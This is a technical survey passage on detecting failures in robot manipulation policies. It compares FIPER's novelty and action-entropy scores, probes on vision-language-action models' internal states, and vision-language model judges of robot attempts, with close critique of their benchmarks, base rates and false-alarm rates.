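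This step is also the easiest to doubt. In the plate example, the gripper comes down a centimetre to one side two seconds before the fingers close. The camera images show this, and a person who had watched plates slip before might predict the failure without knowing anything about the policy. Experiments are needed to show whether a VLM can do the same. The argument is stronger when the arm is still moving normally but the policy's plans have begun to diverge from one another, because nothing in the scene yet shows the problem.

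The policies in the FIPER experiments take one or two camera images and the robot's own position as input. A VLM could receive the same images, but it would have no record of which ones the policy has learned to handle. For example, a slightly oversized block may look ordinary to a VLM even though it is outside the policy's training data.

The policy's actions don't fully determine the outcome either. The chance spills and confident mistakes described earlier can happen without either warning sign, so a monitor inside the policy could miss them too.

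### How FIPER detects unfamiliar inputs

FIPER uses random network distillation (RND) to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Other researchers first developed RND to make learning programs explore new situations. FIPER applies it to the policy's embedding, the list of numbers that the policy's encoder produces from the camera images and that the policy uses to generate its actions.

Two further networks take this embedding as input. One, the target network, has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output, but only on embeddings from successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues used 50 of these for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

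$$s_{\text{RND}}(O_t)=\lVert f_\theta(O_t)-g(O_t)\rVert_2$$

Here $O_t$ is the input at time $t$, $f_\theta$ is the predictor and $g$ is the target network. The target's output is arbitrary, so the predictor can learn to match it only for inputs like those in the successful rollouts. A large distance therefore indicates an unfamiliar input.

The embedding matters because its encoder learned together with the policy, so it tends to discard visual details irrelevant to the task. Römer and colleagues also tried RND on the raw images, and it performed significantly worse. They suggest that such a detector can't separate the visual noise in raw images from signs of failure. An external monitor could run RND on camera images, but it wouldn't have the policy's encoder to filter out this noise.

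### How FIPER measures uncertainty about actions

FIPER's second score is action-chunk entropy (ACE). At each planning step, the monitor samples between 30 and 256 action chunks from the policy, depending on the task, and measures how widely they scatter.

Variance, the obvious measure, gives misleading results when a task has several good solutions. Suppose a robot may pick up either of two blocks 20 centimetres apart. If half of the sampled plans reach for the left block and half for the right one, the variance is 100 square centimetres, although every plan leads to a block. If the plans instead scatter evenly over eight centimetres of empty table between the blocks, the variance is only about five square centimetres, although the policy has no clear target.

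Entropy ranks these cases correctly because it depends on how many places the plans are spread over, regardless of how far apart those places are. With one-centimetre cells, the two tight groups have an entropy of 1 bit, and the scatter over eight cells has 3 bits.

Estimating the entropy of whole chunks would take far too many samples, since the number of possible chunks grows exponentially with their length. FIPER therefore treats each future timestep separately and adds up the results:

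$$s_{\text{ACE}}=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\left(-\sum_{c}p^{\,i}_{c}\log_2 p^{\,i}_{c}\right)$$

$H$ is the length of the chunk, and $p^{\,i}_{c}$ is the share of sampled plans that put the robot's hand in cell $c$ at future step $i$. The cells divide physical space, so a high score means the policy's sampled plans move the hand along different paths.

This also avoids a problem with STAC, the detector in Sentinel that compares successive plans. When a policy commits to one of two blocks, its old plans are split between the left and right blocks and its new plans all go to one, so STAC registers a large change although nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that ACE can miss failures if the people who demonstrated the task worked in very varied ways, because entropy is then high even in successful rollouts, which raises the threshold.

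### From two scores to one alarm

FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps, so a single odd image has little effect unless it is part of a run. When Römer and colleagues reduced the window to one step, the monitor flagged most of the successful rollouts and raised alarms only slightly earlier.

The monitor raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds at the same planning step, because each sign can have harmless causes. A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and its actions can be briefly uncertain in a rollout that succeeds. Römer and colleagues tested this rule against one that raises an alarm when either total is too high. They also compared the band, the constant threshold and the step-by-step threshold. Only the step-by-step threshold lacks the false-alarm guarantee described earlier for conformal prediction. Brackets mark detection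 times where the monitor flagged nearly all rollouts.

| Alarm when | Threshold | TWA | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Step by step | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| | Band | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| | Constant | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Either score is high | Step by step | 0.51 | 0.53 | (0.02) | 1.00 | 0.05 |
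| | Band | 0.54 | 0.58 | (0.08) | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| | Constant | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

Requiring both signs reduces false alarms but delays the alarm, since the monitor has to wait for the slower score. Römer and colleagues suggest the "either" rule for work in which a failure could injure somebody or damage expensive items. With the constant threshold, this rule catches 93 per cent of failures at an average of 0.20, but flags 57 per cent of the successes.

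The threshold matters as much as the rule. Replacing the step-by-step threshold with the band leaves balanced accuracy at 0.78 but delays the average alarm from 0.30 to 0.47. Römer and colleagues conclude that thresholds with a guarantee are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

### FIPER's results on five tasks

Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with four other monitors, including STAC and the score used in FAIL-Detect. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proposed FAIL-Detect in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* Like FIPER, it learns only from successes. It trains a model that turns random noise, step by step, into embeddings like those in successful rollouts. For a new embedding, it runs the model backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. The score is the squared length of that noise, which is larger for unfamiliar embeddings because they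 lead back to noise far from the centre of the noise distribution.

In the three simulated tasks, the robot pushes blocks into boxes of the same colour (Sorting), places a block in a target area (Stacking), or pushes a T-shaped object into position (PushT). In the two real-world tasks, it folds a rope into a pretzel or pushes a chair under a table. The researchers provoked failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks, the position of the chair and the way the rope lay. Each cell gives TWA, balanced accuracy and detection time, in that order.

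| Task | Test rollouts | FIPER | FAIL-Detect's score | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 0.54 / 0.66 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.48 / (0.46) |
| Stacking | 800 | 0.62 / 0.73 / 0.28 | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.49 | 0.59 / 0.66 / (0.38) |
| PushT | 300 | 0.55 / 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.55 / (0.26) | 0.58 / 0.71 / 0.52 |
| Pretzel | 20 | 0.68 / 0.85 / 0.33 | 0.58 / 0.65 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.67 / 0.44 |
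| Push Chair | 20 | 0.83 / 0.96 / 0.27 | 0.78 / 0.92 / 0.26 | 0.73 / 0.88 / 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.65 / 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.69 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.68 / 0.42 |

On average, FIPER is the most accurate of the three and detects failures earliest. The experiments also partly support the idea behind it. Both of its scores were clearly higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in changed ones, so they measure more than novelty. However, the difference between failures and successes was generally smaller for scores based on actions than for those based on inputs, and Römer and colleagues infer that failures are harder to detect from a policy's outputs. This weakens the case for looking for warning signs in the planned actions, although FIPER's action score, ACE, reached a TWA of 0.63 alone, compared with 0.59 for its input score alone.

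### How far these results go

FIPER's lead comes mainly from the two real tasks. Each had 20 test rollouts but counts as much in the average as a simulated task with hundreds. Over the three simulated tasks, the average TWA is 0.57 for FIPER, 0.55 for FAIL-Detect's score and 0.54 for STAC, all close to the baseline of 0.50.

The average detection times also compare monitors with very different false alarm rates. FIPER flagged 35 per cent of successful rollouts, and as many as 56 per cent in PushT, whereas FAIL-Detect's score flagged 16 per cent and STAC 17 per cent. The comparison is fairer when FIPER uses the band, which lowers its false alarm rate to 16 per cent. It then catches 72 per cent of failures, compared with 55 per cent for FAIL-Detect and 52 per cent for STAC, but its average detection time of 0.47 is later than their 0.35 and 0.42. The average covers only detected failures, so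 some of that delay may come from additional failures that could only be caught late. Still, at nearly equal false alarm rates, the results show that FIPER catches more failures, but not that it catches them sooner.

For each monitor, Römer and colleagues selected the window length (from 1 to 50 planning steps) and threshold type that gave the best TWA on the same five tasks they report. This favours all the monitors, and perhaps FIPER most, because it has two windows to choose and most of the others have one. Like the choice of VLM for Sentinel, this selection requires labelled failures.

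The windows chosen for FIPER were 25 and 50 planning steps, but no Push Chair rollout lasted longer than 22 steps and no PushT rollout longer than 38. At least one of the two totals in PushT, and both in Push Chair, therefore ran from the start of the rollout. Römer and colleagues criticise STAC for the same practice. The step-by-step threshold partly corrects for this, because it compares each total with those of successful rollouts at the same step.

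These figures don't show whether the alarms came before the error. Römer and colleagues divided the alarm time by the longest permitted rollout and did not mark when failures began. In some pretzel rollouts, they had twisted the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The twist is not visible in the first images. It becomes apparent after the robot puts down one end of the rope and the rope springs back, and by then a camera can record it too.

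The comparison also includes no VLM monitor. Römer and colleagues left VLMs out because they consider them unsuitable for early prediction, so they assert this limit without testing it. They could have tested it on their Push Chair rollouts, which come from Agia and colleagues, who had already run GPT-4o on that task. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy there was 0.95, almost the same as FIPER's 0.96, but the proportion of successes differs between the two papers, so the test sets were probably not identical. GPT-4o answered only twice per rollout, so its results can't show how early it could have flagged a failure.

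### Monitors trained on a VLA's internal states

The policies tested in FIPER were small networks for single tasks, and Römer and colleagues left VLAs to future work. Park and colleagues later ran ACE on two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, in the simulated LIBERO-10 tasks. Uncertainty about actions gave little warning in these policies, with balanced accuracy between 0.60 and 0.67 and TWA between 0.51 and 0.57. The conditions were unfavourable to ACE, however, because Park and colleagues sampled only ten actions at each step, far fewer than FIPER does, and OpenVLA produces single actions instead of chunks.

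Classifiers trained on the policy's internal states did better. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these states contain information about success and failure that is similar across tasks. A small network can therefore learn from successful and failed rollouts of some tasks and monitor others. At each timestep, the SAFE detector converts the internal state into a score for how likely the task is to fail. Unlike FIPER, it needs examples of failure for training.

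Park and colleagues set out to fix a flaw in how SAFE is trained. Researchers usually know only whether a rollout failed, so SAFE labels every timestep of a failed rollout as a failure, including the early ones in which the robot was doing well. One version, SAFE-MLP, also sums its outputs from the start of the rollout, so its score can only rise.

Park and colleagues' monitor, Hide-and-Seek, learns from the same whole-rollout labels but doesn't apply them to every timestep. It computes a failure score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 from recent internal states, and its training has two parts.

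The first compares a failed rollout with a successful one. Only the highest score in each matters, and the failed rollout's peak should exceed the successful rollout's peak by a margin $m_r$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{inter}}=\max\left(0,\; m_r-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

This lets the network find the telling moment by itself, wherever it occurs. The second part looks for the timestep at which the score of a failed rollout rises most sharply, and takes this as the probable onset. It then trains the network to give higher scores after that point than before it:

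$$\mathcal L_{\text{intra}}=\max\left(0,\; m_o-\bar s_{\text{after}}+\bar s_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{before}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{after}}$ are the average scores on either side of the jump, and $m_o$ is another margin.

Park and colleagues trained the monitor on 210 rollouts from seven of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on new rollouts of those tasks and on the other three tasks. On the unseen tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0. SAFE-MLP reached 0.78 and 0.80, and a version of FAIL-Detect's score that also used failures reached 0.55 and 0.68. On a real robot arm running π0.5, Hide-and-Seek scored between 0.91 and 0.97 in four tests of about 40 rollouts each.

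Another experiment used the score to choose actions. At each decision, π0 generated several action chunks, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate on LIBERO-10 rose from 83.4 to 87.4 per cent. The gain is small and comes without a margin of error. But to choose well among plans, the score must contain some information about actions that the robot has not yet taken, and an external monitor has no access to those actions.

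Park and colleagues included a VLM monitor in one comparison. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct the images up to the present moment, asked whether the robot was currently in a failure state, and flagged a rollout if the model answered yes at any timestep. On OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 0.71, against 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek, and each judgement took 2.3 seconds, against a thousandth of a second for Hide-and-Seek. They conclude that the policy's internal states give a richer signal than images alone. But Hide-and-Seek had been trained on failures from the same benchmark, while the VLM, a fairly small one, had not. The result also provides no evidence about early warning, because the VLM was asked about present failure and balanced accuracy ignores timing.

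They also concede that some failures are perception problems that the action-related states may not capture, and suggest adding visual observations to the monitor.

### Whether these alarms come before the failure begins

Park and colleagues measured their alarms against the onset of failure. They gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the full recording of each failed rollout and had it mark the first frame that showed an irreversible mistake or behaviour clearly past recovery. Four researchers then checked 76 of these labels and agreed with them in 91 per cent of their ratings, allowing for small differences in timing.

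The table gives Hide-and-Seek's average lead time before these onsets, as a fraction of the rollout, with the standard deviation across three random splits of the tasks.

| Policy and tasks | Lead before onset | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, tasks used in training | 0.042 ± 0.043 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| OpenVLA, unseen tasks | 0.019 ± 0.016 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| π0, tasks used in training | 0.078 ± 0.030 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
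| π0, unseen tasks | 0.052 ± 0.093 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The average alarm comes before the onset in all four cases. Neither Römer and colleagues nor the published reruns of FAIL-Detect's score establish this for their monitors. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after the onset in three of the four cases, and on OpenVLA's unseen tasks they were late by 27 per cent of the rollout. The SAFE-LSTM version, which doesn't add up its outputs, gave earlier alarms but was less accurate. On π0, its alarms came before the onset by 20 per cent of the rollout on the training tasks and by 4 per cent on the unseen ones, where its balanced accuracy was only 0.61.

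Hide-and-Seek's lead is short, and in two of the four cases its standard deviation is larger than the lead. The lead is also small compared with the uncertainty about when failure begins. For π0 on LIBERO-10, GPT-5.2 placed the onset 48 per cent of the way through the failed rollouts on average. Liu and colleagues used a different VLM to label their own rollouts of π0 on the same benchmark, and their figures imply an onset at about 24 per cent for the failures that SAFE-MLP detected. The samples differ, but the gap between the two estimates is three times the longest lead in the table. If the onsets were as early as Liu and colleagues' figures imply, Hide-and-Seek's alarms might well count as late.

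Park and colleagues' other results suggest why the lead is short. When they trained a similar network with every timestep of a failed rollout labelled as a failure, its balanced accuracy dropped by about 19 points on both policies. They also plotted the internal states in two dimensions. States from failed and successful rollouts overlapped heavily, and the two groups separated much more clearly when timesteps before the onset of failure were counted as successes. So before the onset, the states of a rollout that will fail look much like those of one that will succeed. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences, but this overlap is evidence against the policy's internal states giving warning long in advance.

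The moments the monitor flags are often visible as well. In one example, the score rises most sharply as a book starts to slip from the gripper and peaks when the robot drops it. An external monitor with good enough vision could also detect the slip.

### OpenVLA's internal states just before a failure

Mahato and Ren trained a simple linear classifier to recognise the steps shortly before a failure from the activity in one layer of OpenVLA. They ran the policy on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 20 times each, and then repeated the runs with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image, recording the layer's activity at every timestep. Success fell from 57 to 17 per cent when the image was partly covered.

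In the failed rollouts with the rectangle, the classifier distinguished the last 15 timesteps before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.97. A measure of how much the policy's actions changed when the image shifted slightly scored 0.50, no better than chance. Without retraining, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.69 on rollouts in which the camera image jittered.

These figures are weaker evidence of prediction than they look. The training and test rollouts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so Mahato and Ren claim only that the steps before failure can be told apart in retrospect.

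The recorded failure times are also a problem. A program logged a failure when the robot took the wrong object, dropped an object or stopped making progress. For other failed rollouts, it used the time limit as the failure time. It counted progress as stalled once the robot had barely approached its target for 25 steps, so the last 15 steps before a logged stall all show a robot that is already stuck. A classifier that recognises a stuck robot would therefore appear to predict the failure. The same problem affects rollouts that ran to the time limit, often long after recovery had become impossible. Only wrong-object and drop failures can test whether a classifier predicts failure in advance, and the published scores don't separate the types of failure.

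The alarms were also frequent. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of timesteps would exceed it, the classifier raised 3.3 separate alarms per rollout when the camera image was unaltered. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 ordinary rollouts, but an operator would still be interrupted several times in a typical rollout.

Mahato and Ren add that their experiment does not show that the internal states contain any information that is unavailable from the camera images. To test this, they propose comparing the classifier with monitors that receive only those images.

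## How well vision-language models recognise failures already in view

An external VLM can judge only from images, so it is unlikely to foresee a kind of failure that it can't recognise afterwards. Researchers have tested this recognition in detail, usually by giving the model an instruction and either a recording of a finished attempt or just images from before and after, then asking whether the robot succeeded.

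Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that, besides monitoring, robotics researchers use such verdicts to reward policies during training, filter training data and rank policies, typically treating them as ground truth.

### Three models trained on manufactured failures

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, which leaves few failures to learn from. The developers of three specialised VLMs therefore made their own.

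*AHA* (2024) presents a VLM that detects failures and explains them in free text. The example failures come from RLBench, a robot simulator, where a program altered successful demonstrations in seven ways. Six of these cause control errors, such as an incomplete grasp, a grip that lets the object slip or a wrong rotation. The seventh sends the robot to the wrong object. *AHA* acknowledges that the model's explanations stay close to the kinds of failure in its training data.

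AHA's published accuracy is about 70 per cent on failures of this kind and 64 per cent on RoboFail, a test made with a real robot arm. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested newer general-purpose models on RoboFail. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-235B both reached 82 per cent, and the much smaller InternVL3-8B reached 77. Pacaud and colleagues attribute AHA's low score to its training only on simulated data, although AHA also builds on an older VLM.

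Guardian is a version of InternVL3-8B trained further on failures. It checks both plans and actions. For a plan, it receives the instruction, a list of sub-tasks and an image of the scene, and judges whether the sub-tasks would achieve the goal. For an action, it receives images from before and after a single sub-task, often from several cameras. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and a type of failure.

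Pacaud and colleagues trained Guardian on about 20,000 examples of actions and 11,000 of plans. In simulation, they made the robot leave its gripper open, narrowly miss the object, pick up the wrong one or put the object in the wrong place. They also created failures from BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations by real robots, by changing the instruction so that it no longer matched the recording or by replacing the final image with the first, as if nothing had happened. They didn't alter the robot's movements in these recordings, so none of the real-world training failures shows a robot fumbling an object.

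The table gives each model's accuracy, first for actions and then for plans. Guardian was trained on other examples from the first two sources, but not on any from the last two.

| Test set | Guardian | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench-Fail (simulated) | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.59 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.59 / 0.83 |
| BridgeDataV2-Fail (real images) | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
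| RoboFail (real robot) | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.70 |
| UR5-Fail (real robot) | 0.77 / 0.89 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.84 |

Guardian's large lead on action failures is on the two test sets that Pacaud and colleagues made in the same way as its training data. UR5-Fail is closer to what a monitor would encounter in use, because its action failures happened while a policy was controlling a real arm. The two large general-purpose models did slightly better than Guardian on UR5-Fail, though the gap is about three of the 140 examples.

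In a separate test on simulated actions, accuracy rose from 0.63 with one camera view to 0.81 with four. It reached only 0.72 when the four views were tiled into a single picture, as they are for AHA, because tiling shrinks each view. Writing out the reasoning before each judgement mattered less than the extra views. A version trained on reasoning traces that answered directly was almost as accurate as the full one, and took 0.7 seconds instead of 4.3.

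Pacaud and colleagues also used Guardian to trigger retries on the real arm, after training it on more data from that arm. The success rate rose by up to 20 percentage points in ordinary conditions, and by 20 to 80 points when a person moved or swapped the objects during the task. The robot attempted each task only five times per condition, so a 20-point gain is one extra success. Still, the results show that recognising a failure after it happens can be useful when the robot can try again.

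*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on robots that do a different task from the one they were given. It creates examples of this failure by pairing a recording of a successful demonstration with another instruction of the same type. For example, a recording of a robot turning a pink block to the right is paired with an instruction to turn it to the left. The model is adapted from PaliGemma2, a small VLM with three billion parameters. Three small classifiers make predictions from its internal layers, and a vote combines these predictions with the model's written answer.

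I-FailSense was right 91 per cent of the time with one camera on simulated recordings from the CALVIN benchmark, the source of its training data. Without such training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68 per cent and GPT-4o scored 58 per cent. I-FailSense lost its advantage on DROID, a collection of real-robot demonstrations. With two cameras, it scored 62 per cent at first and 74 per cent after its classifiers were trained on DROID. Qwen2.5-VL scored 75 per cent with no training on the task.

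A model with 75 per cent accuracy can still raise many false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that Qwen2.5-VL flagged 91 per cent of the mismatched DROID recordings, but also 40 per cent of the correct ones. I-FailSense flagged 79 per cent of the mismatched recordings and 30 per cent of the correct ones. In simulation, Qwen2.5-VL with one camera accepted 59 per cent of the mismatched recordings as successes. The same model can be too strict in one setting and too lenient in another, and an operator needs labelled examples to tell which.

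I-FailSense's most striking result should be read with care because the test set contained only failures. Grislain and colleagues rebuilt a set of 400 AHA failures, and their model flagged 89 per cent of them, although it had never trained on control errors. A model that always answered "failure" would have scored 100 per cent.

### The same models on recordings from elsewhere

These models did best on data like their own training data. To test how well they work on other data, Navasardyan and colleagues assembled 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them recorded on real robots. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally while a policy or a person was controlling the arm, rather than being staged or created by editing. The team tested 13 VLMs and averaged each one's balanced accuracy over the sources.

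Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 0.75 and GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B at 0.69 each. All five specialised failure detectors scored lower than these four models. Navasardyan and colleagues also compared each specialised detector with the general-purpose model it was built from.

| Specialist | Made from | Specialist's score | Original model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
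| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| I-FailSense | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

They conclude that training for failure detection made the models worse at it outside their own data. The evidence is fair for three of the five models. I-FailSense and its original model both perform at chance, and the version of I-FailSense tested had trained only on simulated recordings. Guardian nearly ties with its original model, but the average includes two sources that Pacaud and colleagues made themselves. Without those sources, Guardian's average falls to 0.596 and the original model's rises to 0.639.

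Some specialist models' published scores were also less impressive than they looked. RoboFAC's was 80.6 per cent, but 79.7 per cent of the test examples were failures, so labelling every example a failure would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, the model flagged all 30 failures but also wrongly flagged 28 of the 30 successes.

ViFailback, a project on real failures of VLAs, has a test set of 445 failures and 55 successes. Answering "failure" every time would score 89 per cent on it, and the general-purpose model on which ViFailback-8B builds has a reported score of 90 per cent. On the 14 sources, ViFailback-8B answered "failure" for almost every recording, so as a monitor it would stop nearly every rollout.

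### Which errors the models miss

The 14 sources differ greatly in difficulty. Gemma-4-31B reached 0.95 on one set of staged failures, but on recordings of contact-rich assembly, in which a person guides an arm to fit small parts on a task board, no model exceeded 0.60 and the average was 0.52. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the image provides evidence for each verdict. Large parts of the image show that the robot has moved the wrong object, but only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole.

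They read a sample of the errors without a fixed protocol and found the same pattern. The models mostly caught wrong objects and wrong colours, but mostly missed slips, grippers that had closed on nothing and objects released in the wrong place. Pacaud and colleagues saw something similar in Guardian, which often mistook a wrongly placed object for a success and confused a gripper that hadn't closed with one that had closed slightly off target.

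Occlusion also makes failures harder to recognise, and extra cameras don't always help. In one attempt at putting grapes in a box, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws from one camera, but two others showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B had all three views and answered "success". In another recording, an apple fell from the gripper on its way to a bowl and never reappeared. When the model checked its answer in its written reasoning, it wrongly stated that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl.

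In the cases that Navasardyan and colleagues read, Gemma-4-31B tended to treat an attempt as successful unless something proved otherwise. Longer reasoning didn't correct this. Its wrong answers averaged 1,868 characters of reasoning and its right ones 1,464, perhaps because it writes more about hard cases. Cropping the recording helped Gemini 3 Flash a little. When it first marked the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded and then judged only that region, its score rose from 0.773 to 0.797, and on assembly from 0.567 to 0.591, which is still not far above chance.

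Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested how well models recognise small differences between images. One example they give is a gripper one millimetre out of line, which looks almost right but is enough to make the policy fail. Their models had to say which of two images showed more progress towards the goal. Some pairs came from different moments of the same successful rollout. Others came from the same timestep of a successful and a failed rollout that had started from the same position.

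Over eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On recordings of real robots, it scored 55.4 per cent. ROVER, a method that prompts a VLM to divide the task into steps and estimate progress in each, scored 72.1 per cent in simulation. ROVER and another progress estimator averaged 73 per cent accuracy when the images were more than seven seconds apart, but only 56 per cent when they were about one to five seconds apart.

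This test differs from judging a finished attempt, so the 54.7 per cent doesn't contradict Gemini 3 Flash's 0.77. It is closer to a monitor's problem in the seconds around the onset of a failure, when a failing rollout still looks much like a successful one. The test may also be hard partly because its pairs of failed and successful rollouts start at the first timestep, before the two have had time to diverge, so some pairs may show no visible difference.

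Training greatly improved the results. Sudhakar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs from the policy's own successes and failures, and it reached 93.6 per cent accuracy in simulation and 90.0 per cent on the real recordings. A version trained only on successes was 26 per cent less accurate at comparing a success with a failure. The images therefore contain much of the necessary evidence, and a VLM can learn to use it. However, this training requires a collection of failures from the policy being monitored, which removes one of the main attractions of an external VLM.

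### What current frontier models can do

Like GPT-4o, Gemini 3 is no longer a leading model. The most recent evidence comes from *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, November 2026), in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots by writing numerical movement commands. With each action, it also had to write a note of what the action should achieve, such as closing the gripper around a purple block. People labelled 400 actions as achieved or failed, and several VLMs judged the same actions from the task, the note and images from before and after.

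GPT-6 Astra agreed with the human labels on 79.3 per cent of the actions, more than any other model. However, 66 per cent of the actions were failures, so a model that always answered "failed" would score 66 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and every open-weight model without special training scored below that.

Balanced accuracy gives a different ranking. Du and colleagues don't publish it, but it follows from their accuracies and error counts.

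| Model | Accuracy | Failed actions recognised | Successful actions recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3% | 93% | 53% | 0.73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5% | 69% | 85% | 0.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 74.5% | 73% | 77% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.5% | 71% | 76% | 0.73 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, after training | 76.3% | 87% | 55% | 0.71 |
| "Failed" every time | 66.0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

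The table omits Claude Fable 5.2, which had the second-highest accuracy at 78.3 per cent, because its published figures conflict. It reportedly judged 75 of the 264 failed actions to be successful, so it recognised only 189 failures, yet it is also reported to have named the right cause for 192.

Du and colleagues describe GPT-6 Astra as the strictest judge of its own failures. It marked only 7 per cent of them as successful, compared with 27 to 31 per cent for the other leading models, but it also marked nearly half of the successful actions as failures. Muse-Glimmer-30B is similarly strict, perhaps because it was trained on about 12,800 actions that GPT-6 Astra had labelled, three quarters of them as failures.

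Some of these rejections may have been right. The annotators reviewed every action on which they and GPT-6 Astra disagreed, and in most cases they accepted the model's answer, which raised the agreement above 90 per cent. However, they made these second judgements after reading the model's explanations, and Du and colleagues report no similar review for the other models.

Without the notes, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell to 25 per cent, mostly because the model answered that it couldn't verify the outcome. The same movement can be a failed grasp or a successful approach, depending on what the robot was trying to do. A policy such as π0 doesn't write notes, so an external monitor would know the overall task but not the purpose of each movement. The monitor would have to judge larger units, such as the sub-tasks that Guardian checks, or infer the purpose from the images.

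These results show that the strongest current models still disagree with people about many single actions, even when the outcome is in view and the intention is written down. This test is too different from the one on whole attempts, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.77, to show whether frontier models have improved since then.

### From a verdict on a recording to an alarm during a rollout

Even a perfect score on these tests would be weak evidence that a model can predict failures, because the recordings usually include the error or its result. Guardian's input includes images taken after a sub-task, which show what happened to the object. For grasps, Du and colleagues also supplied images of the lift that followed, since images of the gripper closing often don't show whether its hold is secure. In the plate example, the lift images would show the plate already tilting.

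Navasardyan and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can anticipate a failure. In one of their sources, 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time, so the final images show an unfinished task.

During a rollout, a monitor has to judge whether the robot is still on course, and none of these tests measures how well models do that. Eight seconds into the plate task, the plate isn't in the cabinet, so a model asked whether the robot has succeeded should answer no, whether or not anything is wrong.

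Checking each sub-task comes closer to predicting failure. If a VLM reports before the arm rises that the robot has not grasped a plate properly, it recognises a failed grasp and also warns that the plate may fall. Du and colleagues found that about three in five of GPT-6 Astra's grasp failures began as the gripper closed, often because it had caught only a rim or an edge, so a monitor would have many chances to give such warnings. But VLMs tend to miss physical details like a weak hold on a rim.

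The mix of examples is unrealistic too, because a working robot mostly succeeds. At the earlier rate of one failure in 20 attempts, a VLM that recognises 77 per cent of failures and 77 per cent of successes would raise between five and six false alarms for every correct alarm.

That calculation still assumes one verdict per attempt. A monitor that is to give early warning has to check repeatedly, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. If it wrongly raises the alarm in 5 per cent of its checks on a rollout that is going well, and it makes 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

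$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64$$

So a monitor that is right in 95 per cent of its checks on successful rollouts would interrupt 64 per cent of those rollouts. To interrupt only 5 per cent, it would have to limit false alarms to about one check in 390.

The 64 per cent is an illustration, because real checks are correlated. Successive images look alike, so a lid that seems open from the camera's angle will probably still seem open a second later. If all 20 checks on each rollout gave the same answer, the monitor would still interrupt 5 per cent of successful rollouts. The true figure depends on how long a monitor's mistakes last, which a test with one verdict per recording can't measure.

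The number of checks also affects comparisons between monitors. The tests of Sentinel's VLM used two checks per rollout. With the same 5 per cent error rate per check, two independent checks would interrupt about 10 per cent of successful rollouts. Repeated checks may also explain some of the errors of the VLM that Park and colleagues tested.

One remedy is to require two alarms in a row. In the example with 20 independent checks, this would cut the share of successful rollouts that are interrupted from 64 per cent to about 4 per cent. But it would delay every justified alarm by one check, and it would help much less if the model's mistakes tend to persist from one image to the next.

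## Whether vision-language models warn before an unsafe event

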